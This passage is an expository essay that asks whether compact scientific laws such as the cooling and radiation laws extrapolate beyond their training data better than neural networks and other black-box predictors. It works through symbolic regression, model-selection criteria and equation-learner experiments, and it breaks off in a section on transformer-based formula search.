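# Compact laws and black-box predictors outside their training data

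## The claim, and what counts as outside the training data

Scientists make predictions with models that range from compact laws to black-box predictors. A compact law is a formula or small set of equations with few adjustable constants, which a person can read and apply. For example, Newton's law of cooling gives the temperature of a cup of coffee at any moment from its starting temperature, the room temperature and a single constant for the rate of cooling. A black-box predictor is a learned model with many parameters that produces predictions but no statement of the relation it uses. Most are neural networks. Legibility is the degree to which a person can read a model, check it and reason from it.

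Legible models are often less accurate than black-box ones. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that in global weather forecasting, the neural network GraphCast did better than the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. But scores like these average over every day in a test period, and most days resemble days in the training data. People who search for equations in data commonly claim that legible models are more accurate on cases unlike the training data, because a law holds wherever its mechanism does, while nothing constrains a flexible model beyond its examples.

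People who make this claim tend to conflate three findings that need separate evidence: that black-box predictors fail on unfamiliar cases, that compact laws do better on those cases, and that the laws do better because people can read them.

### A version that can fail

The training regime is the range and combinations of conditions that the training data cover, and extrapolation is prediction for conditions outside it. Let d be the distance of a case from the training regime, with d = 0 for cases inside. Write E_L(d) for the average error of the best legible model at that distance, and E_B(d) for the average error of the best black box on the same cases. Then

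G(d) = E_L(d) − E_B(d).

G(0) is the accuracy lost on familiar cases by using a legible formula. The claim assumes that G(0) is above zero, since otherwise there would be no black-box advantage to reverse, and that G(d) falls below zero beyond some distance, the crossover. "Best" has to mean best on familiar cases, because choosing the formula that happened to do well far from the training data would decide the question through the selection itself.

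The claim comes in three strengths:

- The cost shrinks. G(d) gets smaller as d grows, and may or may not reach zero.
- The cost reverses where a correct law is known. G(d) goes negative in fields where scientists already have the right relation, or where a search has found it.
- The cost reverses in general. Far enough out, some legible model has the smaller error, whatever the field.

If G(d) stayed positive in a single field however far outside the training data the tests went, that would be strong evidence against general reversal. It would count against conditional reversal only if the field had an established law.

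Whether the black box's advantage shrinks depends on whether the errors are compared by difference or by ratio. Suppose the legible model errs by 2 degrees and the black box by 1 on familiar cases, and by 10 and 8 degrees on distant ones. The difference has doubled, from 1 degree to 2, while the ratio has dropped from 2 to 1.25. The two measures always agree on a reversal, where the legible model has the smaller error, because a negative difference means a ratio below one. But the reversal may happen so far from the training data that both models are useless there.

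Conditional reversal also becomes a tautology if a "correct law" just means a formula whose error stays small outside the data, because correct laws then extrapolate well by definition. The claim has content only if somebody can identify the law independently of the test, for example from earlier experiments or because the experimenter generated the data from a known formula.

### Who makes it

Most statements of the claim come from work on symbolic regression, which looks for a formula that fits data. Ordinary regression starts with an equation of a fixed form and adjusts only its constants. Symbolic regression also tries different forms, built from operations such as multiplication, logarithms and sines, and usually favours short ones.

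Kim, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Integration of Neural Network-Based Symbolic Regression in Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, wrote that a formula can extrapolate better than a neural network, assuming that it correctly describes the process behind the data. Their experiment shows how much this assumption matters. They built a network whose units compute functions such as squares, sines and products, so that one can read a formula off it after training. They generated data from known functions with inputs between −1 and 1, trained the network 20 times on each function, and measured the error of the resulting formulas on inputs between −2 and 2. The correct formula tended to have an error orders of magnitude below that of the other formulas, even though they came from the same network under the same pressure towards brevity.

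Later papers do not always keep the condition. *Symbolic regression for defect interactions in 2D materials* (2025) does, saying that a formula can go beyond the data if it captures the underlying laws. *Learning Governing Equations of Unobserved States in Dynamical Systems* (2024) claims only that, in a model that combines known equations with a neural network, replacing the network with a formula can improve extrapolation. *A universal equation to predict Ωm from halo and galaxy catalogues* (2023), a cosmology paper, says without any condition that analytic equations generalize better than neural networks to data unlike the training set. It presents this as an established finding, based on one earlier study.

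Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) word the claim most boldly in *ERBench*, a benchmark for equation-finding programs. They describe the models that equation discovery aims for as "inherently generalizable", and write that flexible models such as neural networks typically fail outside their training distribution. To illustrate this with the cooling law, they fitted a polynomial to the first 35 minutes of cooling, choosing it by a criterion that rewards fit and penalizes extra terms, and gave the same task to PySR, a widely used symbolic-regression program. Both followed the curve during those 35 minutes. After that, the polynomial predicted temperatures below that of the room, which is physically absurd, while PySR's formula was much more accurate.

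The example is odd for this purpose, because a polynomial is also a formula that a person can write down and read. The two curves differ in whether their form matches the process. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) has a figure in which a polynomial and a discovered formula both continue well past the data, and the discovered formula is preferable only because one can recognise it as a decay multiplied by an oscillation. Together, the two examples suggest that legibility and good extrapolation are separate properties that sometimes coincide.

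Some applied work also disputes the claim. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022), on programs that estimate hard-to-measure quantities in chemical plants, warns against expecting a formula built from data alone to extrapolate accurately. It recommends using physical laws and engineering principles as the building blocks of the search for a formula. This supports the reversal where scientists already know a good deal, but counts against the general version of the claim.

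The tautology also appears in practice. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) tests formulas on inputs strictly outside the training range and treats low error there as a proxy for having found the true expression. This is a sensible working method, but the low error cannot then also be evidence that true expressions extrapolate. Low error can also mislead. Kahlmeyer and colleagues point out that x² and x² + log x are almost indistinguishable for large x. The logarithm adds about 17% to x² at x = 2 but less than 0.05% at x = 100, where slight noise would hide it. A program that missed the term would therefore pass a test far outside its training data. For that reason, Kahlmeyer and colleagues score programs mainly on whether they recover the known formula and give less weight to predictive error.

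### Three sorts of legible model

"The legible model" in E_L(d) can be any of three quite different things, and evidence about one transfers poorly to the others.

A discovered formula gets both its form and its constants from data, through a search like PySR's. An empirical formula has a form that people chose from experience or rough theory, and constants that they fitted to data. For example, chemists estimate the vapour pressure p of a liquid at temperature T from log p = A − B/(C + T), where A, B and C are fitted for each substance. Handbooks list the temperature range over which each set of constants applies, because this formula has a training regime too.

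The remaining kind is the physics-based simulator, a program that solves known equations numerically and approximates what it can't resolve. Weather services have relied on these simulators for decades. The core equations of atmospheric motion are compact, but the full program is much larger. It divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes, and many important processes, such as the rising air in a thunderstorm, happen inside a single box. Modellers represent processes too small or complex to resolve with tuned approximations called parameterizations. Messori and colleagues list parameterized convection, finite resolution and systematic biases among the limits of physics-based models, and note that parameterizations that work well in most conditions may do worse in extremes. A simulator therefore has parts tuned to past conditions, which can fail outside those conditions much as a fitted formula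 can.

It is also only partly legible. A meteorologist can read the equation for the conservation of momentum and say what every term does, but has to run the program to forecast next Tuesday's rain. To find out why the program produced a particular storm, the meteorologist usually has to run it again with something changed.

The core of a simulator does not depend on the historical record. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond the record* that the equations of motion do not change at the highest temperature anyone has measured. If a simulator has a smaller error than a neural network in unprecedented heat, that is evidence for building known physics into a model, but much weaker evidence that being compact or readable helps.

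### What makes a case new

Cases can fall outside the training regime in different ways, so distance from it is not a single quantity. For example, suppose a model learns from cups of coffee that started between 60 and 90 °C, stood in rooms between 15 and 25 °C, and cooled for 35 minutes.

If a cup is left for two hours, the cooling time is outside the observed range. The law of cooling still predicts the cup's temperature well, because its exponential levels off at room temperature, but a flexible model may not.

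Suppose that all the 90-degree cups in the training data were in warm rooms and all the 60-degree cups were in cool ones. A 90-degree cup in a cool room would then be a new combination of familiar values, and checking each value separately would not reveal that it was new. Whether a learned model predicts this case well depends on whether it has learned the separate effects of cup and room temperature or only their joint pattern.

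Putting a lid on the cup reduces evaporation, so the coffee cools more slowly. The mechanism has changed, although starting temperature, room temperature and time may all still be inside the training regime. The law keeps its form, but its constant is now wrong. If the cup is put in a freezer, the form fails too, because the temperature stalls while ice forms. Here the compact law and the black box are both wrong, and there is no particular reason to expect the law to be less wrong. A person who can read the law might notice that the cooling constant assumes an open cup, and measure it again. Legibility helps that person correct the law, but G(d) does not reflect this benefit unless the test allows for the correction.

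Reversal is therefore most plausible for values beyond the training range and least plausible for changed mechanisms. A study that reports success or failure "out of distribution", the usual machine-learning phrase for data that differ from the training data, does not specify which kind of difference it tested.

Weather records show that the distance is easy to misjudge. Van Velthoven and colleagues use a measure that is a good example of d: the amount by which a new value exceeds the old record for that place and calendar month, divided by the local year-to-year variability of the monthly extreme. If the old record is 40 °C, the new value is 43 °C and the standard deviation of the monthly maxima is 1.5 °C, the new record has a depth of 2.

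This depth is measured against one place's own past. A global forecasting network has a single set of parameters for the whole planet, and 43-degree air unheard of in one city may be ordinary in the training data for a hotter region. Van Velthoven and colleagues note this, and also that an atmospheric state can be unfamiliar without breaking any record. They add that records of equal depth may not be equally novel to different networks. They count records against the years 1979 to 2021, but the training data of one of their networks end in 2018 and those of another in 2021, so the same hot day can be further from one training set than from the other.

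The most striking case is the rain that fell on Dubai in 2024, which was about twice the largest amount in the training data for that region. Messori and colleagues report that a learned model still forecast it up to eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues (2026), whose study they cite, attribute this to "translocation", meaning that the network had learned from comparable storms in other parts of the world. The event was therefore outside the range of the training data for the Gulf, but probably not outside the range of the training data as a whole.

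### Are the tests really outside?

The obvious geometric definition of "inside" uses the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around pins on a board. This definition works well with one or two inputs, and it gives the expected answer for the coffee cup watched for 35 minutes.

The hull definition breaks down when there are many inputs. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, start from a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in n dimensions. As n grows, a new point will almost surely fall outside the hull of N earlier points unless N exceeds roughly 2^(n/2)/n. Taken at face value for n = 100, that is about 11 trillion training examples. So many are needed because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional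 ball lies close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, the outermost 5% of the radius contains more than 99% of the volume. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already concluded that, for high-dimensional data, even ordinary generalization requires extrapolation in the hull sense.

Balestriero and colleagues then checked real images. They randomly picked some of the 512 internal features that a standard image-recognition network computes, and measured what share of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share was 90% with 10 features, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Since networks recognise images outside the hull very well, the researchers concluded that lying outside it does not indicate failure.

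Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputed part of this. He found that most test samples fall inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks, just before the output. But both papers conclude that hull membership is a poor guide to error, which matters more here than their disagreement. Bonnasse-Gahot found that measures of closeness to the training data track accuracy better.

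The most thorough check on whether supposedly hard tests are hard comes from materials science. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) sets up more than 700 tasks from three databases of computed material properties. Each task removes one group of materials from the training data, such as every compound containing magnesium or every crystal with a given symmetry, and tests models on that group. The main quantity to predict is formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements.

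Most of the tasks turned out to be easy. When Li and colleagues left out one element at a time, their best neural network scored an R² above 0.95 (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average) on 85% of the elements. A much simpler model built from decision trees did so on 68%. These models describe an element by attributes such as its electronegativity and its position in the periodic table, so the training data still contains elements similar to the missing one. A language model that treated each element's symbol as a bare token did not have these attributes, and it came last on most of these tasks despite good scores on ordinary ones. How new a case is to a model therefore depends partly on how the case is described to it.

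Li and colleagues therefore distinguish data that differ statistically from the training set from data that lie outside it in the model's own representation space. They projected each material's internal representation onto a plane and measured how densely the training data covered the area around it. Earlier work had presented success on structures with five or more elements, after training only on simpler ones, as an emergent ability of large networks. But 92% of those structures lay within the region that the training data covered, so by the classification above they are new combinations. The error on them was even lower than on the ordinary test set.

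The models failed, however, on compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. When oxygen was left out of the training data from one database, 87% of the oxygen compounds fell outside the region the training data covered, and the R² for those compounds was close to zero. Li and colleagues attributed the failures mainly to chemistry, because the relation between composition and energy in these compounds differs too much from the relation the models learned from others. This is close to a change in mechanism. In the largest database, raising the number of hydrogen-free training structures from ten thousand to a million made the error on hydrogen compounds about five times larger.

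Balestriero and colleagues showed that several popular ways of flattening data onto a plane make points look more enclosed than they are. They did not test the technique that Li and colleagues used, but the same concern plausibly applies to it. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their density measure matches individual errors only loosely. G(d) has a further problem, because a distance measured in one model's internal features is specific to that model. A fair comparison with a formula needs a distance that both models share, such as one in the physical inputs.

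Li and colleagues did not test a compact formula, so their study covers E_B(d) but not G(d). They found that a random forest, which was among the weakest predictors on ordinary tests, was the best or second-best on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. It averages 100 decision trees over 273 descriptors of each material, and nobody could read it as a law. A model can therefore do worse than others on familiar cases and better on unfamiliar ones for reasons unrelated to legibility.

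## How each kind of predictor continues past its data

A trained model returns a number for any input, even one far outside its training data. That far out, the number depends mostly on the model's design, which is quite different among the common kinds of black box.

A perfectly black surface at absolute temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, about 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Suppose each kind of predictor learns this relation from measurements between 280 and 300 K (roughly 7 to 27 °C), where the power rises from 349 to 459 W/m², and then has to predict the power at 400 K, which is 1,452 W/m².

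### Trees, Gaussian processes and neural networks

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of thresholds, such as whether T is above 299 K, and predicts the average of the training outputs that fell into the same group. All the thresholds lie within the range of the training inputs, so an input of 400 K exceeds the highest one and lands in the same group as 300 K, as would 4,000 K. A random forest averages many such trees and a boosted ensemble adds them up, so both also stay constant beyond the last threshold. In the example they predict about 459 W/m², which is 68% too low.

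A random forest can't predict a value above the largest one in its training data. This prevents it from forecasting record highs, but also from making absurdly large predictions. That may partly explain why a random forest held up comparatively well on the unfamiliar hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen compounds that Li and colleagues tested.

A Gaussian process starts from an assumed mean, often the average of the training outputs, and corrects it using the training points nearby. A function called the kernel sets how strongly one point influences another. A very common choice is

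k(T, T′) = s² exp(−(T − T′)² / 2ℓ²),

where s sets the size of the corrections and ℓ the distance over which the influence fades. With ℓ = 20 K, the kernel between 400 K and the nearest training point is less than four millionths of its maximum, so the prediction has returned to the mean. In the example that is 402 W/m², which is even worse than staying constant. Fitting a curve as smooth as this one would usually give a larger ℓ, and the prediction would then follow the curve for longer before turning back.

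Gaussian processes also give an uncertainty, which grows away from the data and so signals that the prediction is less reliable, but it never exceeds the prior standard deviation s. If s matches the spread of the training outputs, about 32 W/m² here, the true value at 400 K is more than 30 standard deviations from the prediction. A linear kernel instead gives a straight line and a periodic kernel gives a repeating pattern, so choosing a kernel involves guessing the form of the relation.

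Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The output of such a network is a patchwork of finitely many linear pieces, so it has to become linear eventually. That leaves open how soon. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, answered this for an idealized two-layer network that is infinitely wide and learns in infinitely small steps. Take a direction v from the origin and a point x₀ = tv far along it. For a further step of length h, the prediction changes by

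f(x₀ + hv) − f(x₀) → β_v h as t → ∞,

where the slope β_v is a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. The slope comes within ε of β_v at a distance of order 1/ε.

Real networks behave much the same way. Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the predictions of trained networks outside the training range, and R² was always above 0.99 for networks of various depths and widths. Outside that range, the networks did well on linear functions but badly on quadratics, cosines and square roots. With suitable settings they also did well on the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is not linear overall but is linear along every ray from the origin. In the radiation example, a network that continues with the true slope at 300 K, 6.12 W/m² per kelvin, predicts 1,072 W/m² at 400 K, which is 26% too low.

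A network can extrapolate even a linear relation badly. Xu and colleagues prove that their idealized network, given enough data, learns a linear function everywhere if the training inputs extend in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when they held one input fixed during training or allowed some inputs only negative values. They connect this to spurious correlations, for example in a set of photographs where camels appear only in deserts. The coffee cup data had the same problem, because the hot cups all stood in warm rooms.

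The older tanh and sigmoid units level off for large inputs. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that the output of a single-input network of these units approaches a constant exponentially fast. The rate depends on the trained weights, so the network may follow the curve for some distance past its data before flattening.

Xu and colleagues also found that networks extrapolate well if their units resemble the function they have to learn. Tanh networks could continue a tanh if the training range was wide enough. Two-layer networks of squaring units could continue a quadratic, but four-layer ones could not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. Choosing the inputs well can have the same effect. If the input is T⁴ instead of T, the radiation law becomes a straight line, which a ReLU network continues well. This requires knowing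 the answer, and Xu and colleagues note that building in the right nonlinearity takes either expertise in the task or an extensive search.

### A short formula that fits and fails

Someone who prefers legible models might fit the same measurements with an exponential:

P = 459.3 × exp((T − 300)/75).

This formula matches the value and slope of the true curve at 300 K. It stays within 1% of that curve across the whole training range, and anybody can read it. At 400 K it gives 1,742 W/m², which is 20% too high.

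Fitting the exponential more closely within the range increases its error at 400 K. An exponential that spreads its error evenly over the range, instead of matching the curve at the upper end, stays within about 0.12% of the true value between 280 and 300 K. At 400 K it predicts about 1,828 W/m², which is 26% too high.

| Continuation from 300 K | 350 K | 400 K | 500 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| True power, σT⁴ | 851 | 1,452 | 3,544 |
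| Return to the training average | 402 | 402 | 402 |
| Constant | 459 | 459 | 459 |
| Straight line with the slope at 300 K | 766 | 1,072 | 1,684 |
| Exponential with the value and slope at 300 K | 895 | 1,742 | 6,610 |

*Radiated power in W/m².*

The exponential is more accurate than the straight line up to about 435 K and less accurate above that. Just above 500 K, even the constant has a smaller error than the exponential. In this case, the legible formula does better close to the data and worse far from it, which is the opposite of what the general claim predicts.

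The mistake is plausible. In 1817 Dulong and Petit described radiative heat loss as an exponential function of temperature, and Josef Stefan did not propose a fourth-power law until 1879.

Being able to read the formula helps a person catch the error. At absolute zero, the exponential gives about 8 W/m², although an object that cold radiates nothing. The straight line gives negative power below 225 K. But these checks rely on physics the person already knows, and the person could check a black box's prediction near absolute zero in the same way. The checks also only rule out candidates, and many other formulas vanish at absolute zero, rise smoothly and fit the measurements.

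### Structural variability

Dakhmouche and Gorji offer a more ambitious account of why laws extrapolate and networks don't. They start from the fact that the very large networks people now train on time series from many fields forecast well at short range but do worse than simple linear or seasonal models at long range.

Their explanation concerns a model's building blocks, each of which is a function that satisfies some differential equation (an equation that relates the function to its own rates of change). For example, a simple exponential satisfies y′ = y, and a sine satisfies y″ = −y. They say a model has high structural variability if its building blocks satisfy many different kinds of equations, which they classify by order (the highest derivative that appears) and algebraic type.

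Their main theorem covers models that lack such variety. In its exact form, it applies when all the building blocks satisfy the same linear differential equation with constant coefficients, whatever values the adjustable constants take. Then, for any error tolerance and any distance, there is a smooth function that fits the training data within that tolerance but lies further than that distance from every function the model can produce. The printed proof has a gap because it limits how far the function can move towards each data point, but a different construction would close the gap.

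This criterion does not separate laws from networks. The family aT⁴ contains the true radiation law, but its fifth derivative is zero for every a, so by the definition it lacks variety. The exponential family A·exp(kT) does not lack variety, because each value of k has a different equation. The criterion therefore ranks the wrong formula above the right one. The theorem's conclusion also does not make the fourth-power family less accurate, because radiation doesn't follow any of the smooth functions that fit the measurements and stay far from every aT⁴.

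Tanh networks do not meet the theorem's condition, because no single equation of the required kind holds for a tanh unit at every setting of its weights. The theorem therefore can't explain why these networks extrapolate badly. The other result, that their output flattens into a constant, explains this much better and has nothing to do with variety.

Dakhmouche and Gorji tested their idea by comparing a standard network with one that combines sigmoid subnetworks of different depths. Outside the training range, the combined network reduced the mean squared error from 1.17 to 0.08 on a sine wave and from 0.22 to 0.15 on a quadratic, but increased it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on a tanh. On electricity data, it reduced the error by 23% over the shortest forecast window and by only 1% over the longest. This fading gain is expected, since the combined network also eventually approaches a constant.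 They did not compare either network with a symbolic law, so the experiment can't show whether laws do better.

### Why a good score in range does not pick out the law

People often choose between formulas with a criterion that trades fit against simplicity. One of the best known is the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable constants and L is the likelihood, the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed data. The model with the lowest AIC wins.

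In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used this criterion to defend simplicity on practical grounds. A formula with many constants partly fits the noise, so its fit to old data overstates how well it will predict new data. Akaike had shown that, under certain conditions, ln L is on average too high by one for each constant, and the criterion corrects for this. The chapter *Simplicity in Model Selection* calls their paper a revelation because it offered a mechanical rule, whereas appeals to simplicity had seemed to require deep insight.

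Akaike's theorem is about repetitions of the same experiment, with inputs from the same range, so it does not show that simple formulas extrapolate better. Myrvold and Harper (2002), in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*, stress this limit and note that Forster accepts it. In Forster's terms, the criterion's goal is interpolative rather than extrapolative accuracy.

They give an example with 100 noisy measurements of the bell-shaped curve 10·exp(−x²), taken at random points between −1 and 1. The candidate formulas are sums of sines and cosines. A sum with five constants tends to fit well, while longer ones start to fit the noise, so the criterion works as intended. But each term repeats every 2 units, so the fitted formula gives about 10 at x = 2, just as it does at x = 0. The true value at x = 2 is about 0.2.

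Myrvold and Harper's other example is Kepler's third law, by which a planet's period grows as the 3/2 power of its distance from the sun. A quartic polynomial with five constants can match the periods of the six planets Newton knew to within about 0.002 years. Myrvold and Harper point out that if all future data were more measurements of those same planets, the quartic could predict them better than Kepler's law does. But the quartic is useless for a new planet. For Uranus, at 19.2 times the earth's distance from the sun, a least-squares quartic gives a period of about 170 years, while Kepler's law gives the correct 84.

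In the radiation example, AIC is poor at distinguishing an exponential from a power law aTⁿ. Both have two constants, so they receive the same penalty. With random errors of 1% per measurement, it would take about 800 measurements between 280 and 300 K for the power law's better fit to stand out by two standard deviations. AIC also can only compare formulas that someone has already proposed.

More data of the same kind does not fix the underlying problem. Cross-validation, which fits a model to one part of the data and scores it on the rest, has the same limit as AIC. Busemeyer and Wang (2000) show in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology* that it adds almost nothing in large samples. The two parts become statistically identical as the sample grows, so a complicated model that fits one part better will almost certainly fit the other better too.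 AIC assumes that one probability distribution generates both the data used for fitting and the data to be predicted. Moll, Steel and Montgomery argue in *AIC and the challenge of complexity* that in ecology this assumption is unlikely to hold for future observations.

Busemeyer and Wang propose fitting the models under one set of conditions and scoring them under another, without refitting. Before scoring, one should check that the first set determines the constants precisely and that the models' predictions differ noticeably on the second. A single measurement at 350 K therefore tests the models better than hundreds between 280 and 300 K. At 350 K the true value is 851 W/m², while the straight line gives 766 and the exponential 895, so a measurement accurate to 1% would rule out both.

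This is a much better way to choose a formula, but it only moves the edge of the data. Some other formula will agree with σT⁴ up to 350 K and differ from it at 1,000 K.

### What fixes the form of a law

If fit and brevity don't single out the right formula, something else has to justify using it beyond the data. Myrvold and Harper look for that justification in Newton's argument for gravity. The constants in the quartic have no meaning beyond the fit, but in Newton's theory each planet's orbit can be used to measure the sun's pull, and the inverse-square law converts that measurement to any other distance. At 7 astronomical units (7 times the distance from the earth to the sun), where none of the six planets orbits, the converted measurements give accelerations between 0.8055 and 0.8120 astronomical units per year squared, a difference of less than 1%.

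The orientation of planetary orbits is separate evidence for the exponent. Newton proved that an elliptical orbit keeps its orientation only if the pull falls off as the inverse square of the distance. If the exponent were −2.1 instead of −2, the long axis of a planet's orbit would turn by about 19 degrees on every circuit, far more than anyone observes.

This is a good argument for Newton, but its strength depends on the range of the measurements. The largest of the six orbits is about 25 times the size of the smallest. The temperatures in the radiation example differ by only 7%, and over such a short range the wrong formula, the exponential above, passes a similar test. If we fix its scale at 75 K and calculate the constant in front from each measurement separately, the values agree to within 1%.

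Fortunately, the radiation law has support that doesn't depend on the range of the measurements. Part of it comes from units. Suppose the radiated power depends only on the temperature, on Boltzmann's constant k_B (which converts temperature to energy), on Planck's constant h and on the speed of light c. Power per area has units of joules per second per square metre, and only one combination of these quantities has the same units:

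(k_B T)⁴ / (h³c²).

The law must therefore be a pure number times this expression, which makes it a fourth power. An exponential would need a temperature scale, such as the 75 K in the fitted formula, and the three constants don't provide one.

Symmetry and conservation lead to the same exponent. Radiation inside a closed oven at a steady temperature travels equally in all directions, and for light this means that its pressure p is one third of its energy density u. Conservation of energy and the second law of thermodynamics together require that

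u = T(dp/dT) − p.

Substituting p = u/3 gives T(du/dT) = 4u, which means u is proportional to T⁴. The power that escapes through a small hole in the oven is proportional to u, so it also grows as T⁴.

Neither derivation refers to the temperatures at which anyone took measurements, so neither gives a reason for the fourth-power law to stop holding at 300 K. Both can fail if their assumptions are wrong. The argument from units, for example, assumes that the list of relevant quantities is complete. If the surface has structures about as wide as the wavelength of the radiation, their size belongs on the list too, and the units no longer imply a fourth power.

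A law in the form of a differential equation can even predict kinds of behaviour that its users have never seen. Dakhmouche and Gorji give the example of a network trained only on smooth flow, which predicts turbulent flow very badly. Turbulence looks completely different from smooth flow, but the Navier–Stokes equations, which express the conservation of mass and momentum in a fluid, produce both, depending on the numbers put into them.

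### Errors in the constants and new processes

A law of the right form still needs values for its constants, and small errors in them can grow with distance. Suppose someone makes 20 measurements between 280 and 300 K, each with a random error of 1%. How well these determine the power at 400 K depends on how much they have to settle:

- With the exponent fixed at 4, only the constant in front is unknown. The measurements fix it to about 0.2%, and the prediction at 400 K has a standard error of about 3 W/m². The percentage stays the same at any temperature.
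- With the power law aTⁿ, the measurements have to determine the exponent too, and they give it only to about ±0.11. The standard error at 400 K is about 50 W/m², or 3.5%, and by 1,000 K it reaches about 13%.
- With a polynomial in T up to the fourth power, there are five free constants. The standard error at 400 K is over 100,000 W/m².

The polynomial shows that a formula can be short enough to write on one line and include the true law as a special case, yet still be useless outside the data if too many constants have to be estimated from the measurements. Theory improves the prediction mainly by reducing the number of constants to estimate.

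Precise constants do not help if a new process takes over outside the data. Real surfaces radiate only a fraction of what a perfectly black surface would at the same temperature, and this fraction, called the emissivity, is very low for polished copper. If a polished copper plate gets hot enough in air, its surface oxidizes and darkens, and it can then radiate more than ten times as much as the polished metal would at the same temperature. Extrapolating from room-temperature measurements with T⁴ would give a prediction far too low, even though the exponent is right. A tree ensemble or a neural network trained on the same measurements would also predict far too little, because measurements of clean copper contain no information about the oxide.

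## Discovered equations and simple formulas against learned models

Theory fixes the exponent in the radiation law. Many fields have no such theory, so the formula has to come from the same data that a black box would learn from. Several groups have compared the two approaches by training both kinds of model on one range of inputs and testing them on a wider one.

### Equation-learner networks

Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, built the type of network that Kim and colleagues later adapted. Its units compute sines, cosines, sigmoids and products of two numbers. A penalty during training removes most of the connections, which leaves a formula short enough to read. Martius and Lampert trained many versions, ranked them by error on held-out data and by number of active units, and chose the one with the best combined rank. The held-out data came from the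 training range, so no data from outside that range influenced the choice.

The simplest task was a pendulum, whose acceleration is proportional to the sine of its angle. The models learned from 1,000 simulated measurements, with angle and angular velocity between −2 and 2 and random errors of about 0.01. The near test extended the range to ±3 and the far test to ±4. The comparison models were a standard network of tanh units and support vector regression, a black box that adds up bump-shaped functions centred on training points.

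| Task | Model | Inside | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Equation learner | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| | Standard network | 0.014 | 0.150 | 0.364 |
| | Support vector regression | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.18 |
| Formula with a triple product | Equation learner | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.35 |
| | Standard network | 0.010 | 0.084 | 0.40 |
| | Support vector regression | 0.010 | 0.071 | 0.39 |
| Pendulum on a cart | Equation learner | 0.010 | 0.062 | 0.180 |
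| | Standard network | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.195 |
| | Support vector regression | 0.012 | 0.227 | 0.639 |

*Root-mean-square errors reported by Martius and Lampert.*

On the pendulum, the equation learner found the correct formula. It was the most accurate model inside the training range, and in the test far outside that range its error was less than a twentieth of the standard network's. Because the readable formula was more accurate than the network in both ranges, this result doesn't show the ranking reversing outside the training data.

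The training range must be wide enough to distinguish the right formula from similar ones. Between −0.5 and 0.5, sin x and the cubic x − x³/6 differ by less than 0.0003, so measurements with errors of 0.01 could not distinguish them. At x = 4, however, the sine is −0.76 and the cubic is −6.67. Martius and Lampert chose a range that covers more than half a period of the sine, which makes the right formula identifiable.

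On the triple-product task, the network could represent the right formula, but training usually missed it. In nine of ten runs, it found a formula that fit inside the training range but drifted away outside it, and the error far outside the range was almost as large as that of the black-box models. When Martius and Lampert removed the cosine from the available units, the network found the right formula and that error dropped to 0.011, but someone working with an unknown law would not know to remove the cosine.

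Another task shows that a wrong formula can pass the far test. The true function contains a variable multiplied by a cosine, and the network replaced this product with a sum of two waves. The sum approximates the product well when the variable is between −2 and 2, the exact range of the far test. Beyond that range, the true term keeps growing, but a sum of two waves stays bounded. *Complex Equation Learner* uses the working rule that low error outside the training range indicates the true expression, and by that rule this formula would have counted as correct.

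The pendulum on a cart obeys equations that contain a division, which the equation learner's units could not perform. Its error in the near test was more than three times the standard network's. In the far test the two were about equal, since the gap between them was smaller than the variation between runs of the equation learner. The readable formula gave no advantage in either test because it couldn't express the law. *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (2018) added division to the available operations, but choosing those operations still means guessing what the law might contain.

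Kim and colleagues used an image-recognition network to turn each of two handwritten digits into a number, and a second network that was trained to add them. The training pairs all had sums below 15. With an equation learner as the second network, accuracy was 92% on sums below 15 and 87% on larger ones. With a ReLU network, it was 93% and 0.8%. The ReLU network was thus slightly more accurate within the training range but much less accurate outside it.

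The collapse was probably less severe than it looks, because Kim and colleagues rounded each prediction to the nearest whole number, so a prediction that was off by 0.6 counted as wrong. It is still surprising, because addition is linear and ReLU networks extrapolate linearly. A likely reason is that the training data contained no pairs of two large digits, while Xu and colleagues' guarantee for linear functions requires training inputs in every direction. Only the addition became interpretable in this system, since the part that recognises the digits remained a black box.

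In a simulation of a weight on a spring, the ReLU network's predictions fell to noise around zero soon after the training period. The equation learner's formula followed the motion for longer but gradually drifted off. The standard approximation that Kim and colleagues used for comparison, which applies the true equation in small time steps, also drifted. Even a correct law can become less accurate the further ahead it is used to predict if it has to be solved approximately.

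### Doubling the range, and going further

Later programs search for formulas with transformers, the type of network behind language models. Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-based Planning for Symbolic Regression*, start with a transformer that reads data points and writes a formula one symbol at a time. They add a search that looks ahead, completes each candidate, fits its constants and gives it the score

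r = 1/(1 + E) + λ exp(−l/L),

where E is the squared error relative to the size of the data, l is the number of symbols in the formula and L is the maximum number. The constant λ sets how much brevity counts.

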